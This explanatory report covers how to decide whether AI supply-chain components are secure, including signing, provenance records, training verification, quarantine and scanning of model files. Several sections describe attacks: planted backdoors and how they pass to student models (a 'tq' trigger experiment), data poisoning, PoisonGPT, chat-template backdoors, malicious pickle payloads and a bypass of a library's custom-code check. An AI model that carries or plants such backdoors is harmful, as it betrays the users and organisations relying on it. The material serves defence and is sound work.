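# Deciding when an AI supply chain is secure: criteria for training data, models and components

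## What an AI supply chain contains and what "no unacceptable risk" means

An AI supply chain is everything from outside sources that goes into an AI system: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Each item, such as a dataset, a model file or a software library, is a component. Hardly any organisation makes all its own components, so whoever builds or deploys an AI system must decide which outside components to accept. An acceptance criterion is a condition that a component must meet before use, and people disagree about which criterion would justify calling a component secure.

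The list of six comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber agency, which first published its guidance on the subject in October 2025. The revised text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), adds advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform. Agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States co-signed it. The American co-signatory, the National Security Agency, released the guidance in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, a notice from a civil-society project on digital policy. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a British innovation company and an Oxford University cyber security centre, divides the supply chain into five layers: hardware,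 compute infrastructure, an "AI core" of data, algorithm and model, deployment, and the integrations and interfaces that users meet. The two lists largely overlap, so it matters little which one an organisation uses.

### How a deployed system comes together

An imaginary hospital wants software to summarise patient records for its doctors. Because the records are confidential, it would rather run a model on its own machines than send them to an outside company. On a public hub, a website for sharing models, its staff find an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. A small firm has adapted this one to medical text. The model has come by an ordinary route, which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes stage by stage.

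An AI supply chain begins with data from web crawls, purchased feeds or internal systems. Annotators or software label some of it, and other programs filter it, remove duplicates and split the text into the short units that a model processes. A vendor can change how it cleans its data without telling anyone downstream. A developer then runs pretraining, a long and expensive computation that sets a model's weights from scratch on a large dataset. Few organisations can afford this, so most others start from a base model that one of those few has released.

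The small firm then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It may have changed all the weights, or frozen them and trained an adapter, a small add-on file that works properly only with the exact base model it was trained with. Developers can also make new models from existing ones by distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", or by merging, which combines the weights of several models with no further training.

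Packaging turns the model into a file. Often someone also quantises the model, storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines. The quantised copy usually keeps the original's name, although its outputs can differ. Some file formats can carry executable code, so an attacker can add malicious code that can infect any computer that loads the file.

The next link in the chain is the hub. The largest, run by Hugging Face (2026), grew in 2025 to more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets. Many of the models are adaptations of a few originals. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, reports 151,448 derivatives for the Chinese Qwen family alone. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models. So the last party to handle a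 file may be neither its original developer nor anyone the hospital has heard of.

The hospital or its contractor handles integration. Engineers write the prompts, connect the model to the records system, filter its output, and choose the software that runs it. The finished system can behave quite differently from the model alone. Integration also brings in a lot of code. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 widely used open-source projects and counted 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. The whole stack contains roughly 392 million lines of code.

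Few organisations can see their whole AI supply chain. At the workshop behind the Oxford paper, 78% of participants told Plexal and GCSCC that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of it. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the accompanying survey, so the figure is mainly illustrative.

### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artifacts, whose logic someone wrote down, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour comes from data and optimisation. A programmer can read a script or configuration file and work out what it will do, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour just by inspecting the billions of numbers in its weights file. People mostly have to run a trained artifact to learn what it does, and tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

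An independent party can also check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the source code with the same tools and comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the hashes match, the program came from that source. This check rarely works for models because of rounding during training. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into parallel pieces and combine the pieces in different orders, and the differences compound during training. Two runs of the same recipe therefore usually produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model came from a different recipe.

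Rounding is only one obstacle to rebuilding a model's weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a model: the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software down to compiler versions, and the hardware. An outsider who has only some of these cannot rebuild the weights.

Researchers disagree about how deep this obstacle goes. In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus called training inherently non-reproducible and ruled out checking a model by comparing outputs. Hatta considered exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem", and a working example has since supported that view. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model of 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can replay each of its training steps on ordinary hardware and get results identical to the last bit. To make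 this possible, they fixed the order of every sum, of the training data and of the exchanges between machines, and they published a hash for each step. Training cost about five times as much as conventional training, partly for which reason they used far less text than a comparable open model was trained on. Their model scores lower than that one on benchmarks. Hatta concedes that full reproducibility is unrealistic to demand for a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices. A successful replay also shows only that the declared data and recipe produced the weights, so a model trained on harmful declared data could still pass.

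Models also take on traits from their data and from their parent models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one that starts from another model's weights and then undergoes more training, compression or merging. A model that borrows only the design or the code does not count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced family trees among them and found a significant resemblance within families.

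Attackers introduce some inherited traits deliberately. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It may make the model worse, or biased about one subject. It may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. The model performs normally on all other inputs.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested how a simple backdoor passes from one model to another. They planted it in teacher models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using the string "tq" to trigger a fixed refusal. They then trained smaller students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. When "tq" stood at the end of the prompt, Qwen students refused 95% of the time after learning from a poisoned teacher, and about 10% of the time after training on the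 same prompts without one. The Llama and Gemma students refused on 87% to 93% of triggered prompts after training on the 150 poisoned examples, even without a teacher. A buyer who vetted only the parent model, or only the new data, could therefore miss the source. The models were small, though. The students in these comparisons also all saw triggered prompts, so the results do not show that a backdoor can pass to a student through clean data. The hospital's model differs from these students because fine-tuning starts from the parent's own weights.

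### Unchanged since when?

Integrity means being unchanged since a stated moment, such as publication. Hashes test for it, and so do digital signatures, which are cryptographic marks showing that the holder of a particular key vouched for a file. Both are useful and easy to use, but the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that such checks compare data with its source and cannot detect changes made before publication. If someone poisoned the medical text before the small firm trained on it, the hospital could download a compromised model whose hashes all match the published ones.

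Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who changed it and how. It covers earlier history than integrity does. One form is an attestation, a signed statement about how a component was made or what checks it passed. Another is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of the models, datasets, software and other parts of a system. People must write these records honestly and as the work happens, because nobody can rerun the training of most models later to check them.

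### What the judgement claims

Declaring that a component presents "no unacceptable risk" means judging that its residual risk, the risk that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place, is tolerable for a particular use. The judgement considers both the chance that something could still go wrong and the likely harm, and it is never a claim of zero risk. How much risk is tolerable, and who may decide, are separate questions. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly says that choosing reputable suppliers "does not eliminate all risk", that outside data should reach "a base level of security" before it enters internal systems, and that each organisation should set its priorities by its own risk assessment.

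The judgement therefore has to cover how a component is used as well as the file itself. A doctor who reads each summary beside the full record will probably catch a missing allergy, but if the summary feeds straight into a prescribing system, the same omission could kill someone, even though the model's weights are identical. The hospital needs assurance, which means evidence and argument, checked by someone, that the component meets a stated requirement. One formal way to get it is conformity assessment, in which the supplier or an outside body checks a product or process against a standard.

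The European Union's AI Act has made "unacceptable risk" familiar in another sense, as the usual name for the top tier of the law's risk scheme, a short list of banned uses such as social scoring. That tier concerns how people use an AI system, so social scoring is illegal even if every component of the system is secure. Summarising patient records is not on the banned list, but a summariser with a backdoor could carry a risk that no hospital should accept.

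Before it could make the judgement with full knowledge, the hospital would need answers along these lines:

| Component | What the hospital would need to know |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts went into pretraining and into the medical fine-tuning? Who could have altered them? Do they include real patients' records, which an attacker might extract from the model? |
| Model | What is the exact base model, and who has since tuned, merged or quantised it? Is this the file the publisher released, and can loading it run code? How does it perform on records like the hospital's own? |
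| Software | Which libraries load and run the model, what known flaws do they have, and who installs the fixes? |
| Infrastructure | Where will the system process and store the records, and who has access? |
| Hardware | Do the machines accept only signed drivers and firmware? |
| Third-party services | Which outside firms can see the records, what may they do with them, and must they report a breach? |

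The hospital can settle some of this itself, such as where the records sit. It was not there when others collected the data and trained the model, so for much of the rest it needs some kind of evidence to stand in for direct knowledge. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a mixture of measures and leaves the weighting to the reader. Behind the mixture lie five different views of what would justify acceptance:

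- A component is secure when its user can verify where it came from and who has handled it.
- A component is secure when someone has examined the thing itself and found nothing wrong.
- A component is secure when its supplier deserves trust.
- A component is secure when its maker followed a process that an auditor has checked against a standard.
- No component can ever be cleared, so the system around it must be able to tolerate a bad one.

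## First view: a component is secure when its origin and handling can be verified

People who hold the first view conclude that buyers should check records, because buyers cannot read a model's weights and usually cannot afford to retrain it. Each party that handles a component signs a statement of what it received, what it did and what it passed on, and the next party verifies those statements before using the component.

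Google's supply chain team has made the fullest case for this view. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, treat training as a "build", the step that turns source code into a finished program. The training code, software framework and datasets are the sources, and the model is the finished package. Software engineers have protected builds for years, and the team extends their methods to AI. On Google's servers, nobody can change production code alone, and every program needs a tamper-evident record of the code and build system used to make it. The team thinks models badly need such records because models are hard to inspect and expensive to replace.

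SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification that grew out of Google's internal rules, argues that scanning code is not enough. Someone can alter the code afterwards, and then nobody knows whether "the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned". Similarly, a month of safety testing on a model is of little use to a hospital that deploys a different file from the one the testers had. This is probably the best argument for the view, since it should also persuade people who would rather rely on testing.

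### From a hash to a public log

A model usually arrives as a folder. It holds the weights, often split across several files, along with a configuration file and the rules for splitting text into units. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for signing such folders in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signing goes like this:

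1. A program computes a hash of every file in the folder. For very large files it can hash portions separately, so that several processors share the work.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. It writes the list in one fixed form, because the same list written two ways would itself have two different hashes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
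4. The program saves the signature in a small separate file, so no model format has to change.

One signature on the manifest covers the whole folder. If anyone changes a single byte of a weights file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If they also edit the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

The weak point is the private key, because a thief who copies it can sign malicious files in the publisher's name for as long as people trust the key. Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign with keys they manage themselves, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, probably because looking after a key for years is a lot of work and easy to get wrong. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that expires shortly afterwards, and signs the model without having to store a key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West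 of ML* explains that users can still verify the model after the certificate has expired.

Sigstore enters each signing event in a transparency log, a public record to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the download page for the signing software, describes how a verifier asks for a "proof of inclusion" that the log holds the signature. Such logs commonly hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until they reach a single root hash that depends on every entry. To prove that one entry is present, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of this tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a log of a million entries, that takes about 20 hashes. A thief who signs as somebody else therefore leaves a public trace. This doesn't prevent the theft, and it helps only if the real publisher watches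 the log.

### Chaining statements about each step

A signature on the finished folder can reveal changes made after signing, but not what happened before. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore adds other signed claims. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim identifies the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim states something else about it, such as its score on a test. Every claim identifies who made it, and the buyer decides whose claims to believe.

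Software engineers often write these claims in a format called in-toto. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. Because one step's output is the next step's input, the hashes link the statements into a chain. In the hospital's case, the small firm's data-cleaning program would sign a statement that it turned raw medical text with hash A into cleaned text with hash B. The training system would sign a second statement that it took text B and base model C, ran code D, and produced model E. A verifier computes the hash of its copy of the model, checks that it matches E, and follows the statements backwards. If someone had swapped the cleaned text between the two steps, the training statement would list a hash other than B and would not match the cleaning statement.

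CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a training data manifest that lists the exact version, origin and hashes of each source, the amount of text, and every cleaning step. It also recommends that developers record the mixture, for example 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums, because an attacker could bias a model just by changing those proportions. Finally, it recommends that they sign each checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights partway through training, before the next stage starts from it.

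Practice is less advanced for data than for models. In 2024, Google's data records did not show whether anyone had tampered with a dataset, and Chaudhuri and colleagues had not settled how detailed the records should be. A record could hold only the dataset's name, or it could commit to every example. Committing to every example would let an investigator check whether a particular text was used in training, but it would make the record much larger. OpenSSF's signing project also started with models and left dataset signatures for later.

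How far should anyone believe a provenance statement? That depends on how hard it is to forge, which is what SLSA's *Build* levels grade:

- **Level 0** has no requirements.
- **Level 1** requires a record of how the producer built the package. It may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, but it catches honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. Forging it now takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. This deters people with something to lose, such as employees.
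- **Level 3** requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own code. To forge a record, an attacker must find and exploit a flaw in the service, which is beyond most adversaries.

Model developers find the upper levels hard to reach. Training runs are long, need special chips and are difficult to isolate, and engineers often improvise or add new data and code midway. Chaudhuri and colleagues were exploring a way around this by reconstructing the inputs from logs that Google's storage systems already keep. The levels can also mislead buyers, because a package's level doesn't cover its ingredients. The small firm could fine-tune at Level 3 on a base model with no record at all.

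### The hospital checks one file

Suppose the hospital has picked the small firm's summariser. Before downloading it, staff should confirm which identity to expect on the signature, using the contract or the firm itself rather than the hub's page. They then run a free command-line tool on the downloaded folder, giving it the signature file and the expected identity. If the tool reports a match, they read the signed statements about fine-tuning and check everything against the hospital's own rules, such as a ban on file formats that can run code.

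CoSAI advises repeating the verification just before the model loads into memory, since someone could alter the file in the hospital's own storage. Hubs can also verify signatures and display a badge, but a buyer who relies on the badge has to trust the hub.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest | A damaged download, or a change that the hub or an intruder made after signing | Anything that happened before signing, including poisoned data |
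| Confirm that the signature belongs to the expected firm | A lookalike model from a stranger, or an altered copy that the attacker signed again | A dishonest firm, or an attacker who controls the firm's account |
| Find the signature in the public log | A signature that someone tried to keep out of view | A stolen identity, unless the firm watches the log and raises the alarm |
| Follow the statements back to the base model and data | A base model or dataset that someone swapped between steps | Harmful content in the declared data, a false statement by the firm, or a base model without records |
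| Apply the rule on file formats | A format that can run code on loading | Harmful behaviour in the weights |

The second check depends most on the hospital's own preparation. In 2023 researchers demonstrated an attack called PoisonGPT, in which they edited a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Google (2023) argued that with signatures, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. That is right for a user who knows whose signature to expect. A user who accepts any valid signature gets no protection, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own identity.

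The hospital might prefer a quantised copy from a community account. The copy's hashes won't match the firm's manifest, and the firm's signature won't cover it. CoSAI says that whoever alters a model should sign the new version and link it to the old one. If nobody has done so, the hospital could verify the firm's original and quantise it itself.

All this takes little effort for the publisher. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue and, according to CoSAI, has done so since March 2025.

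### The G7's list of ingredients

Signed statements help a buyer only if they contain what the buyer needs to know. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", the AI bill of materials of the previous section. The cyber agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It contains 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What the record would contain |
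|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with what tool, plus the author's signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's parts, producer, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's version, hash, producer, training methods, limitations and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, hash, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware list if one exists |
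| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

For a dataset, a supplier would record who contributed the data, whether it came from web crawling or a commercial agreement, how people or programs cleaned and labelled it, and, for synthetic data, what method generated it. The sensitivity element covers personal data and medical records, which the hospital would want to know about.

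The list covers model lineage in less detail. The supplier can name the predecessor it fine-tuned or distilled in a general description of the model, alongside capabilities and limitations, but there is no separate element for the predecessor's hash. Since altered copies often keep the original's name, an honest answer could still leave the hospital unsure which file the supplier started from.

The working group also considered adding an element for the system's level of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromise could do. It agreed that autonomy matters but did not make it a separate element, noting that countries may deal with it in other ways, such as safety requirements. A summariser whose output a doctor reads and one that triggers prescriptions could therefore have much the same record, unless the supplier explains the difference under data flow or intended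 use.

None of the elements is mandatory. Whoever writes the record need not be the company that made the model, and may enter "unknown" for the model's version, or for its hash if they have no access to the file. The signature shows who wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. A later section covers how complete and accurate real records are. The group says that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient on its own, and that organisations must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

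Supporters of verification disagree about whether such lists are the right way to record this information. In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues thought that SLSA provenance, together with the description that publishers already attach to models, could carry the same information. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that remains an individual draft, Sharif objects that the two common formats for bills of materials record lineage without cryptographic verification. Sharif proposes a signed chain from the training data to each answer the model gives. The G7's hashes and author signature meet part of that objection, but they do not link each training step to the next as in-toto statements do.

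### Proving that the declared data produced the model

A trainer can sign a false claim about the training data, so several groups have looked for ways to check such claims without repeating the whole training run.

One approach is to retrain samples of it. The trainer saves checkpoints and hands them over with the data and code. The verifier picks a segment, starts from the reported checkpoint W₀, trains on the declared data, and compares the result Ŵ with the next reported checkpoint W₁. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch as

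‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

which is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that the weights moved. Rounding differences between chips make a small mismatch normal, so the verifier sets a tolerance.

*SciCheck* (2026) reports that researchers defeated an early version of this scheme, Proof-of-Learning, by building false logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Choi and colleagues added two defences. First, they derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of one example changes both, so a cheat can't work backwards from the desired model. Second, they test whether each checkpoint fits the most recent training data unusually well, as a model briefly does with examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data that supposedly preceded it, the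 record is probably false.

With 1% of the data sampled, these added tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments, mainly on a 124-million-parameter model, they detected records that spliced two training runs together and records with invented checkpoints. But a verifier cannot test for examples that nobody declared. Large secret additions caused a visible jump in the weights, which retraining could confirm, but a modest addition in a few segments went undetected. The researchers acknowledged that their method could not yet detect inserted backdoors, which are the main worry for a hospital. The verifier also needs access to the trainer's confidential data and weights.

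*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that narrows that gap. At every update of the weights, the trainer's own machines write a signed record containing a hash of the data batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The system also immediately replays a random 1% of updates and checks the results. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training with this method took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The public certificate need not reveal the training technique.

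Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of secretly added data at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Detection might fail, however, if only a few updates are false. If each update has a 1% chance of replay, a trainer who falsifies *k* updates escapes every replay with probability 0.99^*k*, which is less than 1% for 500 false updates, 37% for 100, and 99% for one. In their tests, Liu and Sharma spread the planted data evenly over the run. An attacker who packed it into a few updates would leave far fewer false updates for replay to catch. A later section discusses how little poison is enough.

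The method also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify a deliberately scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation took place without revealing its contents, could remove the need for this assumption, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, their own 2-billion-parameter model would take up to about three minutes per update.

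Hardware offers another way to verify how a component was handled. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot change. The chip can attest to an outsider that a particular program, identified by its hash, is running inside. Most such environments are on ordinary processors, while large models need graphics chips, so running all of the training inside one is often impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design that keeps only the critical steps inside the sealed area and spot-checks the results from the graphics chips. Newer graphics chips have protected modes of their own. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the whole attestation takes about 1.2 seconds on a system built around one such chip, NVIDIA's H200. That figure does not include any slowdown of the training itself. The buyer must also trust the chip's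 maker.

Reproducible training, as in OPEN-1B from the previous section, requires the least trust because a replay needs no special chip or scrambled program. But it made training about five times as expensive, while Liu and Sharma's method slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. Developers can therefore prove a model's training history with less overhead if buyers will take more on trust. Both demonstrations used models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the largest in use.

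### What a verified history is good for

The main objection to the whole view is that a signature covers a file's history, not its behaviour. If the small firm had collected poisoned text in good faith, every statement in the chain would be true, the firm could reach SLSA Level 3, and the hospital's model would still pass every check in the table. Supporters accept this, and CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The SLSA specification also excludes organisations that deliberately make malicious software.

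Supporters of this view reply that verification establishes who is responsible. A supplier who signs a false claim can't easily disown it later, and buyers can stop trusting that identity everywhere. This works well against an established company with customers to lose, but does little against someone who signs with a new account and never uses it again. CoSAI goes too far in suggesting that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can clear a firm if someone else altered the file after it was signed, but if the file was already bad, the signature is evidence against the firm.

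Supporters also argue, more convincingly, that records make recall possible. If a researcher found poisoned data in a widely used medical dataset, every organisation could search its lineage records for models derived from it, and the hospital could learn within hours that its summariser is one of them. Without records, it might never find out. Google (2025) expects tamper-proof records to automate much of this work after a compromise. However, recall can't begin until somebody finds the problem, and the hospital would have relied on the model in the meantime. Recall also finds only the models with an unbroken chain of records back to the dataset.

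Verification can help decide which models to admit, even if it cannot settle whether a model is safe. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that every component must pass before entering a trusted environment. The supplier provides two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run logs. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, any embedded code, scan results, basic tests, and the permissions the component needs when it runs. The gate verifies the available evidence, runs its own scan, then allows, quarantines or blocks the component and records why.

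The worked example is a model from a public hub, with no signing identity and in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would get it released, such as a safer format or a signature. If the organisation also has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate would then block the model if it made an unexpected network connection.

The proposal is useful to a buyer like the hospital because it gives missing evidence a definite consequence. Under a looser policy, staff might note that a model lacks provenance and install it anyway. But the proposal is still a position paper, with a plan to measure delays, false alarms and the burden on staff but no results. A strict gate might quarantine so much of a public hub that people start granting exceptions, which Tan and colleagues also intend to count. They accept that scanning files cannot reliably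 reveal a subtle backdoor. Their planned test for that case uses backdoored models with insufficient provenance, which the gate can hold back for lack of paperwork. The gate would have no such reason to hold back a backdoored model with complete and truthful paperwork.

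## Second view: a component is secure when it has been examined

A backdoored model with truthful paperwork can pass every check of its origin. People who hold the second view would therefore judge a component by what it contains and does, whoever made it. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for its staff, applies this principle to malware. If a scan finds a malicious payload, staff must not load the file, even if the publisher appears credible.

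The main argument for this view is that honest suppliers can pass on compromised parts without knowing it, as the small firm would if it had tuned the hospital's summariser on poisoned text. Records can also be false, but an examination doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. It can catch ordinary faults too, which no signature would reveal, such as a quantised copy leaving allergies out of its summaries.

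Many buyers currently have neither good records nor a good examination. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, warns in *SAFE-AI* that most organisations will acquire and run models with "little or no method" of determining the risks. HITRUST, a certification body with roots in American healthcare, has written a requirement that organisations inspect downloaded models, software packages and agent tools before using them, and act on what they find.

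### From quarantine to approval

Guidance from several agencies, combined with Oxford's checklist, gives a fairly complete acceptance procedure. For the hospital it would go like this:

1. **Quarantine.** Staff download the model to an isolated machine that has no patient records, no working passwords and no route into the hospital's network. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the American agency wrote with several allies, tells organisations not to run imported models in their normal environment right away.
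2. **File-format check.** Staff list every file in the download and choose a format that holds only weights if one is available. If they have to accept a riskier format, they write down why.
3. **Malware scan.** They scan all the model files before loading any of them. They also scan the software that comes with the model, including example notebooks, which people tend to assume are harmless.
4. **Data screening.** If the hospital brings in outside text to tune the model further, it holds that text on a separate system too. Software looks for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and reviewers look for errors, duplicates and gaps. The ACSC (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, wants data "free from malicious, unwanted, and unauthorized content".
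5. **Behavioural tests.** Staff run the model on a fixed set of cases: records like the hospital's own, and deliberate misuse, such as a record with instructions to the model hidden in it. They save every prompt and result as evidence.
6. **Approval of one exact version.** The hospital enters the model in an internal registry with its hash or revision number, approved use, risk rating, named owner and next review date. Its systems load that version and never simply "the latest".
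7. **Retesting at each update.** A new version counts as a new component. The NSA recommends a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before redeployment, and a way to return quickly to the last good version.

The format check and the scan have to come before the behavioural tests, because merely loading a file can trigger an attack. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the American standards institute NIST, also recommends that an organisation define its criteria for security checks and continuously monitor its model registry for changes. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a team that already likes a model to explain away a bad result.

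NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of the Australian-led guidance, points out that retesting by comparing new results with a reference dataset is useless if someone has poisoned the reference data as well.

Institutions combine this view with the first. The registry uses a hash to tie the test results to one file, and under Oxford's checklist, staff halt approval if they can't trace where a model came from and what its developers trained it on.

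### Why loading a model can run code

A model file could be just a list of labelled numbers, but for years most developers have saved models with pickle, the built-in way to store almost any object in Python, the main programming language for AI. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the computer follows them one at a time. Some create lists or fill in numbers, while others import a function by name and call it. Complex objects need those calls, but the format doesn't restrict which functions a file may name. An attacker can name one that passes commands to the operating system, and those commands run as the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

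SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the weights. It has no instruction for calling a function, which removes this path. Adoption seems to be growing, though the two available counts cover different groups of models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

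A buyer who needs a pickle file can load it with restrictions. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, now does this by default and permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model the default list would block. Some library maintainers switch the restriction off so that their users' models keep working. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that uses each library's source code to create a separate list of permitted functions for that library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests, but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

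Weight-only files leave other paths open for an attack, most obviously custom code. Weights need a program that arranges them into a working model. Standard libraries include this program for common designs, but an unusual design may need code from the model's own repository. The buyer then has to trust that code instead of the file, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

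Hugging Face's diffusers library, which draws about seven million downloads a month, has a check to stop such code from running without the user's consent. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that security researchers found several ways around this check. The library made the check at one point and loaded the code at another, so a repository could pass the check and still run unreviewed code. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026 by moving the check to when the code loads.

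A model may be unsafe to load even if its format describes its structure in plain data. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that advertised safer loading, and each flaw let a crafted model run code. Both tools read a text description and turn it back into program objects, so their safety depends on how strictly they check the description. While discussing one of the flaws, Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code". The developers have since fixed all six.

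Many models come with a chat template, a small program that puts a conversation into the layout the model expects and runs every time someone uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing the template can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The hospital should therefore compare the template in its copy with the original developer's, and run its behavioural tests with the exact template it will deploy.

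### What a malware scan can find

A model scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for functions that the file would call. Three free scanners rely mainly on function names. ModelScan has a list of dangerous functions, Fickling has a list of safe ones, and PickleScan has both. But a function's name often doesn't show whether the call is harmful. Many harmless image-recognition models use a Python function called getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, and an attacker can use it too.

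Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that looks at how a file would use each function. It follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, extracts the steps that matter and asks a language model whether they look like normal loading. They compared it with the other three on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
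|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates cover only the files each scanner could read. DITTO's results also depend on the language model it uses. With one small alternative model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations rather than damaging attacks. With another, it made no mistakes. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

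False alarms matter for a procedure like Oxford's, in which staff are told to run ModelScan on everything and PickleScan on pickle files. If PickleScan flagged harmless files as often as it did in this comparison, a strict ban on flagged files would block more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

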